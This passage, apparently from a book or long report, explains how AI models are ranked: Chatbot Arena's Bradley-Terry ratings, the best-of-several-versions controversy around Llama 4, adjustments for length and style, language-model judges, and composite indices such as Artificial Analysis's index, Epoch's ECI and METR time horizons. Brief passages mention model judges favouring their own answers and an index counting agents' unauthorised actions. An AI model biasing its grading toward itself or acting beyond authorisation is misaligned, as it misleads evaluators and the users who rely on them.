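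A computer looks for the ratings that make the votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 votes out of 100, and B beats C in 64 out of 100. A's rating is then 200 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76 per cent of the time, even if no one has compared the two. Voters therefore don't have to compare every pair, of which there are 19,900 among 200 models. But the formula reduces each model's strength to a single number, as Recht and colleagues' simple model of ImageNet scores did.

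Ratings have a margin of error. After 1,000 votes against equally good opponents, the standard error of a model's share of wins is 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points, so the 95 per cent interval extends about 22 points each way. To account for this, Chiang and colleagues ranked each model by counting the models whose intervals lay entirely above its own and adding one. Models with overlapping intervals therefore often shared a rank.

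### Different people on one scale

On this scale, a vote for a correct proof counts as much as a vote for a charming birthday poem. The law school rankings also combined different kinds of things, but the magazine chose their weights, while the weights in Chatbot Arena depend on who visits the site and what they ask.

Suppose programmers prefer model A to model B in 80 per cent of their votes, while people who want poems prefer A in only 30 per cent. If programmers cast 60 per cent of the votes and people who want poems cast the rest, A wins 60 per cent of all votes (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30) and ranks first. If programmers cast only 30 per cent, A wins 45 per cent and ranks second, even though the models and each group's preferences are the same.

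The mix of questions on the real site has changed considerably. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical study of the site, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that questions in Russian rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. They also cite a sample of 33,000 conversations in which dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

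It is harder to establish how far individuals disagree with the overall ranking. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) compared the ranking from everyone's votes with a separate ranking for each of 115 active users. With the Bradley-Terry model, agreement averaged 0.04, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people. But some of these users had cast only 25 votes, spread over as many as 20 models, and so few votes would produce an unreliable personal ranking even for someone with average tastes. When Gârbacea and colleagues used the Elo method, which adjusts two ratings a little after each vote, the same users' average agreement rose to 0.43. This large change suggests that the low figure reflects the method and the shortage of votes as well as people's tastes.

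There is better evidence that people's standards change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all 14 pairs of models that people had often compared in both years, and overall it went from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Individual voters, tracked by network address, also became harsher. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often as before.

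This favours asking people to compare answers instead of grading them, since a grade from 2023 would mean something different in 2024. It also shows a limit of the ratings, which measure how a model does against other models but not whether people find its answers good enough. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023. Yet people rejected both answers roughly one time in five at the start of the period and about as often at the end.

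### Adjusting for length and formatting

By 2024 some small, cheap models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, ranked surprisingly high. The site's operators suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with headings and bullet points. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang estimated how much these features affected the votes and removed their effect from the ratings.

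They measured the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length:

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, d, a gap of 20 tokens is small between answers of 520 and 500 tokens (0.02) but large between answers of 40 and 20 tokens (0.33). They then added d to the Bradley-Terry formula, along with similar terms for headings, bold type and lists, and estimated the effect of each together with the ratings.

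A hypothetical model always writes three times as much as its opponents, so that d is 0.5, and wins 64 per cent of its votes. The ordinary formula puts it 100 points ahead. If a length difference of 0.5 is worth 40 points, as estimated from all the votes, the model's adjusted lead is 60 points, and it would be expected to win only 59 per cent of votes against answers as long as its own.

The adjustment changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, a small model from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, rose to share first place on hard questions, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached third. Length mattered far more than formatting. The operators later extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

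Li and colleagues point out that length may correlate with quality. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare answer, and often better for that reason, so the adjustment may remove credit the model deserved. They hoped to run randomized trials to separate the effects of length and quality. A trial could measure how much length sways people, but the operators would still have to decide whether to treat a preference for long answers as an error to correct.

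Developers also adapted to the voters, as Goodhart's law predicts. In April 2025 an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users soon noticed that Meta's public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the voting. The operators published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), they wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

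### Publishing the best of several scores

Later that month Singh and colleagues published their study, which draws on two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, which they disclose. They had become suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model on the site under false names, and could then publish the best one and withdraw the rest. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons and recorded how the disguised models answered questions about their identity. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, all from the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to university laboratories.

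Choosing the best of several scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. The average roll of a die is 3.5, but if you roll two dice and keep the higher number, the average is about 4.5. The same happens when a company enters identical copies of one model and keeps the highest rating. With 1,000 votes per copy, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. Statisticians have worked out how far the highest of several such scores lies above the true value on average:

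| Copies entered | Average height of the best score, in standard errors | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

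Real versions of a model differ, so part of the gain is genuine. Suppose a company has ten versions whose true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score again has an error of 11. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, so the best score will be about 1.54 × 23 = 35 points above the average version's true rating. On average, 27 of those points are a real advantage with the site's voters and 8 are luck, and a rival that could enter only one version would get neither. Fresh votes will remove the 8 points but not the 27.

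### Who gets the questions and the votes

Developers also learn from the site, because each comparison sends them a real user's question. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of this data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of comparisons. The highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. The operators had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though they had officially retired only 47.

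The questions are valuable because they recur. Of the questions that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came back word for word in January. To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training data taken from the site. They tested the copies against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. As the share of data from the site increased, the share of wins rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a different kind of test, on which the three copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. Pupils' gains in the district that Daniel Koretz studied did not carry over to a different test either.

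Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain. The Bradley-Terry model infers how A would do against C from their results against B, which works only if all three faced similar questions. In Singh and colleagues' analogy, if Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, we can guess how Tom would do against Ronald at chess but not at tennis. The researchers also ran a simulation with four models in which the questions shifted from one kind of task to another halfway through. Retiring one of the models at that point changed the ranking of the others.

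### The operators' reply and the new rules

Arena's operators disputed much of this. They replied that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. They said large companies entered more because they made more models, and that Cohere itself had tested nine since January. They also wrote that open models appeared in 40.9 per cent of the data, not the 8.8 per cent the study reported. These figures differ largely because they use different definitions of "open". The lower one covers only models whose makers publish their training data or code as well as the weights, and adding Singh and colleagues' own figure for open-weight models brings it to nearly 39 per cent.

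The argument about inflated ratings was more substantial. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much the simulated versions varied, and that the researchers had chosen this variation arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is plausible for the part due to luck, since the method used for the table above gives about 14 points.

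Arena added that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. If a company publishes the best of 27 identical copies, each with 1,000 votes, and the winner then collects 3,000 more, the average inflation falls from 22 points to between 5 and 6. But companies announce a model's rank on the day of its release, when few of those votes have come in. Arena also saw nothing wrong with the part of the gain not due to luck, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that this help is unfair, because a company can use it only if it knows about it and has several versions to enter.

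The two sides hardly disagreed about the facts of the two identical copies. Arena pointed out that their ratings, 1052 and 1069, were within each other's margin of error. A company that publishes only the higher rating exploits this random variation.

The operators changed several rules. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the votes behind the leaderboard. That September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it began to mark ratings as preliminary for every model that had been tested under a false name. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also require a developer who wants a rating published before release to confirm in writing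 that the public will get the same model, a requirement that directly addresses what happened with Llama 4.

Arena did not adopt the study's main proposals, which were to publish every score and to cap the number of versions developers can test at a time, for example at three. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. In 2025 the operators promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, but they now commit only to releasing "a fraction" of the site's data.

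### A lead of a few votes

First place gets far more attention than second, but Huang and colleagues (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

This is less surprising given how few votes can separate closely rated models. If a model has won 500 of 1,000 votes against equal opponents, removing one win lowers its share from 50 to 49.95 per cent and its rating by about a third of a point, so removing three wins is enough to erase a one-point lead. Removing three votes at random would usually leave the order unchanged, but someone looking for weak spots can pick the votes that matter most. The models at the top are often practically tied, which a table listing them as first and second conceals, but the finding does not mean that the whole ranking is arbitrary.

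A small lead at the top of the table can tempt anyone with an interest in the result to manipulate the vote. The operators limit the number of votes from one network address, screen out automated traffic and discard conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering. In September 2025 they also began removing votes from people whose voting patterns were statistically abnormal.

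### From university project to company

The operators turned the project into a company in the spring of 2025, around the time of the dispute. Within weeks it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *年入1亿美元！两个90后伯克利室友，搞出最赚钱的AI生意* (2026). That September it began selling evaluations to developers and other businesses, which pay to have the site's users test their models in detail. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that by June 2026 these sales were bringing in money at a rate of $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

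By the summer of 2026 the site had collected 82 million votes, and the largest AI companies all entered their models. Unlike NIST, which scored the speech recognition contests of the 1980s and had no stake in who won, Arena now earns its money from companies whose models it ranks, though it also builds no competing models. Evaluation before a public release is free, and none of the sources on its business reports that a customer has bought a better rating. Still, the company has a reason to keep its largest customers content, and outsiders need the full voting data to check that this has not affected the ratings.

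The company now measures more than preferences. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The ranking is based partly on what happens while the agents work, such as whether a user has to correct them. In October the company added an Alignment Index, which counts failures such as actions the user had not authorised.

### Language models as judges

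Collecting votes from people is slow, and a developer may want to compare fifty versions of a model overnight. Many developers therefore use another language model as the judge. The judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry formula can turn these choices into ratings, as it does with human votes.

Model judges have some of the same weaknesses as human voters. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the order of the answers sways model judges. In 2026 Arena found a similar bias among human voters in one of its new formats, who favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term to the formula to correct for this. With a model judge, a simpler remedy is to ask twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the verdict stays the same.

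Human and model judges both tend to reward presentation. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to judge deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or contained bad grammar. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 study, found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of how well a model behaves.

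Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers, is a bias that human voters don't share. Suppose people are evenly divided between two models' answers, but one of the models, acting as judge, picks its own 60 per cent of the time. That bias alone gives it a lead of 70 rating points. Swapping the order of the answers does not help, because the judge favours its own answer in either position. The bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may simply have written better ones, so researchers need people's verdicts on the same answers to tell the difference. A judge that is not in the contest avoids the most direct form of the problem, though it may still favour models that write as it does.

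Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a judge can agree with people on most single comparisons and still rank the models differently. Random mistakes mostly narrow the gaps between models, but mistakes that all favour one model can move it up several places even if they affect only a few per cent of comparisons.

Arena had dismissed Singh and colleagues' training experiment partly because it used a language model as the judge. In October 2026, Arena itself began using a language model to judge whether an agent's command had failed because of the agent's own mistake. The simpler rules it used before had sometimes counted an empty search result as an error. An engineer can check this kind of verdict by reading the record of what the agent did, but there is no similar way to check a verdict on which of two poems is better.

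## Composite indices that join many benchmarks

Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep writing new questions, but a benchmark with a fixed set of questions becomes saturated as models improve. Top scores get so high that it no longer separates the best systems. Evaluators have responded by combining many benchmarks into a single index, so that they can replace saturated tests and still publish one ranking.

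### How FrontierMath Tier 4 wore out

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps mostly secret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes the hardest part as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Two are public, and Epoch AI tested models on the other 48.

In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13 per cent, one problem ahead of a Google model, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. By then AI models had solved every problem at least once, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

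The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults in two problems in January 2026, and GPT-6 Astra was tested on a revised version. But scores on the original problems had already risen a long way.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of these problems and 55 per cent of those OpenAI could not see. With so few problems the difference was not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what would be expected if access had inflated the model's score.

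A saturated test gives little information because nearly every answer is predictable. In item response theory, the information from one question is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, and at p = 0.976 it is 0.023, less than a tenth as much. Test-makers can keep a test useful for longer by varying the difficulty of its questions more widely. But *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* points out that when 1,000 questions are spread over a wide range, few are at the right level for any one model, so the results are noisier.

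Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried to make existing tests more informative by choosing different questions for each model, as some computerised school exams do for each pupil. They used the answers of 102 models to estimate the difficulty of every question in six benchmarks. They then gave each new model whichever question would reveal most about it, given its answers so far. With ten questions per benchmark, their predictions of a model's rank on a related benchmark were off by about 10 places on average, compared with 20 for an earlier way of picking ten questions. They tested this on partly trained versions of six fairly small models. The method doesn't help when even a test's hardest questions are too easy.

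### Artificial Analysis's weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes comparisons, calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + ... + w₉s₉

Each s is a model's score on one test, from 0 to 100, and each w is that test's weight. The weights add up to 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives these for version 5.0.1:

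| Category | Test | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (routine work in business software) | 5 |
| | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5 |
| Coding | FrontierCode (changes to existing software) | 15 |
| | Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | 10 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15 |
| | CritPt (research problems in physics) | 10 |
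| General | AA-Omniscience (recall of facts) | 15 |
| | HLE-Diamond (hard expert questions) | 10 |

Each category counts for a quarter of the index, so anyone can check a total by averaging the four category scores. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the published index is 26.0.

The weights are conventions, since nothing about language models makes coding exactly as important as science. Avoiding made-up answers counts for a third of Artificial Analysis' fact-recall test, and someone choosing a model for medical advice might want it to count for more. The company also publishes indices for single professions, which are weighted differently. In its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, office projects count for 30 per cent of the finance and accounting index.

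Another convention lies in how the company fits AA-Briefcase onto the scale. Graders, which are themselves language models, compare two models' reports and spreadsheets, and these comparisons contribute to an Elo rating like those in chess. The company converts it to a score:

score = 100 × (Elo − 500) / 2000

The company counts anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 100 as 100. On this scale, a lead of 100 Elo points becomes a lead of 5. Suppose an index had only two equally weighted tests, and model A led by 4 points on one while model B led by 100 Elo points on the other. B would rank first because its 5-point lead is larger than A's 4-point lead. If the company had divided by 4,000, B's lead would shrink to 2.5 and A would rank first with the same test results.

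Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered. GPT-5.2 led the new version with a score of 51. In August 2026 the company switched to newer grader models, which raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Changes in the published scores over time therefore partly reflect the company's decisions about tests and graders.

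### Epoch AI's joint estimate of ability and difficulty

A weighted average works only if every model takes every test. That is impractical over several years, because old models fail almost all the new tests and new models pass almost all the old ones. Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for this situation. It joins 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and most models have taken only some of them.

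The method resembles equating in school examinations, with models that took both an old test and a new one in the place of anchor questions. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, looking for values that fit the whole table of scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the item response formula that Paquin and Jain fitted to MMLU, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C is the model's ability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's ratings, with the benchmark in place of the opposing model.

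Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The formula would therefore give the same ECI of 150 to a model that took only WeirdML and scored 59 per cent and to one that took only ARC-AGI and scored 72 per cent. A model's ECI must rise by about 35 points to lift its WeirdML score from 20 to 80 per cent, but by only about 13 points to do the same on ARC-AGI.

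Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This choice doesn't affect the order of the models, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which days are hotter. Other choices can affect the order. Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand, but if it adds five mathematics benchmarks, mathematical skill will count for more. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which matters most when two models have few tests in common.

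*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows how other reasonable choices change the values. It uses more benchmarks overall but drops eight that people find easy, includes human test-takers, and treats each setting of a model's thinking effort as a separate test-taker. Epoch AI instead publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark.

Neither index has equal units, which is a common weakness of commensuration. On a thermometer, one degree is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that raw scores, Elo ratings and the ECI all lack this property. A rise from 130 to 140 has the same effect in the formula as a rise from 150 to 160, but nothing outside the formula shows that they are equal gains in ability. We therefore can't tell from a graph of the index whether progress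 is speeding up.

In September 2026 the two indices ranked different models first. The ECI figures come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the others from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | ECI | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 61 |

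Lee's breakdown suggests a reason. When Epoch AI fitted the index to mathematics benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170. On software benchmarks alone it got 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. The mix of mathematics and coding in an index therefore affects which model it favours. The lead of 2 ECI points was also small. On a benchmark whose difficulty lies halfway between the two models, it corresponds to an expected gap of about 4 percentage points if the slope is like WeirdML's, or about 10 if it is like ARC-AGI's.

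### METR's scale of human working time

In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed a scale measured in human working time, a unit that people outside the field can understand. It timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

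The calculation is close to Epoch AI's:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.7 would complete 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The 50 per cent threshold is a convention. At 80 per cent, the same model's horizon would be 15 minutes.

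Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it, while METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people. METR's scale therefore stays the same when new models arrive. But the time depends on who does the work. A programmer who knows a piece of software may fix a problem in ten minutes that would take a newcomer two hours. The scale also depends on the choice of tasks, and very long ones are expensive to time. A horizon of one hour does not measure how long the model itself works, and it is weak evidence of how the model would do on jobs unlike the test tasks.

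### How a weak model can change the winner

Instead of averaging scores, an evaluator can rank the models on each task and add up the ranks, with the lowest total winning. This avoids converting between scales but has another problem. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. A's total is 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7 and B's is 8, so A leads.

A third model, C, is then added to the comparison. It comes last on the three tasks that A won and falls between B and A on the other two.

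| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 9 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 8 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 13 |

Adding C puts B ahead of A, although neither A's nor B's scores have changed. C is worse than B on every task and worse than A on most. The same reversal happens with the mean win rate, a common rule that calculates the share of other models a model beats on each task, then averages those shares. Adding C raises B's mean win rate from 40 to 70 per cent, while A's stays at 60.

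This is an old problem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. In terms of benchmarks, the rule should:

- produce an overall ranking from any set of task rankings
- put A above B if every task does
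- order A and B only by how the tasks order those two
- not let a single task decide everything

Adding up ranks breaks the third condition, and comparing models in pairs by which wins more tasks breaks the first. If three tasks rank the models ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two tasks to one, so there is no overall winner.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Adding model C can't change the average of model A or model B. But someone has to put the scores on a common scale, as Artificial Analysis did with its divisor of 2,000. The company also fixes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, so models added later can't change it.

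In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt writes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top contenders. He adds that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive rankings are to irrelevant changes. This is awkward for the makers of composite indices, because varied tasks are an index's main attraction.

### How many tasks a developer must rig

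Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark*, used the same theory to study cheating. They treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate, so a developer who trains a model on a task's questions is like someone who bribes a voter to move one candidate up the ballot. They assume that this training puts the model first on that task and leaves its other results unchanged.

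For every model on two leaderboards, they calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to bring that model to the top, then took the median.

| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The average score is easier to rig than the mean win rate, as an example with ten tasks and many models shows. A cheating developer's model scores 60 on every task, and the leader averages 65. Training on two tasks raises the model's score to 100 on both and its average to 68, which puts it first. If the model instead competes on mean win rate, and beats half of the others on every task while the leader beats 93 per cent, their win rates over the ten tasks add up to 500 and 930 points. Training on a task can add at most 50 points to the model's total, so the developer needs to train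 on nine tasks to overtake the leader.

Gordienko and colleagues also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every case. They caution that this offers little protection in practice, because a developer may easily find a good enough set on a particular leaderboard.

The calculation assumes a fixed list of competing models. Although the mean win rate best resists one kind of manipulation, it is open to another if a developer can enter extra models, since a well-placed one may help the developer's main model without any training on the test. Companies did enter many versions of their models in Chatbot Arena, though for a different advantage.

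### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

These reversals matter less because, to a large extent, the same models do best on every test. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed Artificial Analysis's results as of July 2026 for 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) that had all taken the same twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. The first principal component, a single weighted sum of the twelve scores, captured 79.4 per cent of the variation.

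*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models. These scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so the result is weaker confirmation than it looks, but earlier work on other leaderboards has found the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that when people take a set of mental tests, the first component usually accounts for only 40 to 60 per cent of the variation.

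Scores on different benchmarks can be correlated even if models have no general ability for an index to measure. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and reading skill rise together because both increase with age. Krakauer lists similar causes for language models: newer models tend to be better at everything, most models learn from overlapping internet text, and developers work to improve their scores on the well-known benchmarks.

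Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the main factor in the scores of open models largely reflects their number of parameters. Zhu reports that when Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish the models' size, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval for the drop includes zero. Zhu had said in advance that he would count only a drop of at least 15 points as support for his hypothesis, so he reported the 14.9-point drop as a failure.

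*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* examined 53 models and found that tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as with one another. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. One test of social bias agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. In one example question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or reasoning badly.

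Adding other kinds of tests would weaken the pattern. In the same data, models better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of whether they answer harmless ones. An index looks more like a measure of one thing when its makers choose tests on which bigger and newer models do better.

None of this rules out a general ability. A larger model may do better on many tests because it has learnt something useful for all of them, which would make size a cause of the ability rather than an alternative explanation for the scores. The correlations alone can't distinguish this from a model that has learnt many separate skills from the same collection of text. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In one such experiment, by Singh and colleagues, the gains from training on Chatbot Arena data did not carry over to MMLU.

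The cause hardly matters for predicting scores. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The simple average of those eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, and using three separate factors raised this to 81 per cent. A single index is therefore a good first guide to a model's score on a new benchmark. It is less useful to a buyer choosing between two leading models released in the same month, because it largely reflects the difference between old models and new ones.

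The common factor may also explain less than it once did. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when some developers began to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence and needs checking in larger samples.

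### Work that the indexed benchmarks leave out

Agreement among benchmarks can't show whether they all omit the same thing. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, looked for one kind of omission. In their example, a human resources employee has to work out some colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread over a handbook, a merger agreement, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some of these sources conflict, and some are confidential.

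A survey covered the 106 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI listed on 8 October 2026, including many that neither company uses in its main index. It checked whether each benchmark, according to its published description, included any of six features of working in an organisation as part of the test.

| Feature | Benchmarks that include it (of 106) |
|---|---|
| Information that is scattered or contradictory | 13 |
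| Deadlines or a required order of steps | 10 |
| People with conflicting interests | 8 |
| Conditions that change during the work | 8 |
| Rules about who may decide or approve | 7 |
| Dependence on other people's work | 3 |

Only 24 of the 106 benchmarks included any of these features, and only 14 of those reported a separate result for one. On the other 10, readers can't tell from a low score whether the model was bad at the task or failed to ask the right person.

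Barres and colleagues used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, for the classification. It had to support every positive finding with a quotation, which guards against invented findings. But it read the papers instead of the tasks, so it will have missed features that a paper did not mention. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert-made data and could gain from demand for new benchmarks.

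Artificial Analysis's documentation describes AA-Briefcase, one of the more realistic tests in its index, as having projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. Yet a model does each task in a separate run, can't consult anyone while it works, and starts later tasks from standard files instead of its own earlier work. These rules make the scores comparable, because every model faces the same situation. But they also remove interaction with colleagues, which is much of what makes office work difficult.

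These features are becoming more common. In a larger group of 522 prominent benchmarks, Barres and colleagues found at least one of them in 33 per cent of the benchmarks published in 2026 and in one of the 49 published before 2023.

### What it costs to replace a worn-out test

An economic model from 2026 treats a benchmark as equipment that loses value over time. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Once the leading AI models get all the easy ones right, only the 20 hard ones separate them, so the test has in effect shrunk to a fifth of its size. Contamination speeds this up. Replacement questions have to be harder, and their cost rises faster than the AI models' ability because fewer and fewer people can write them.

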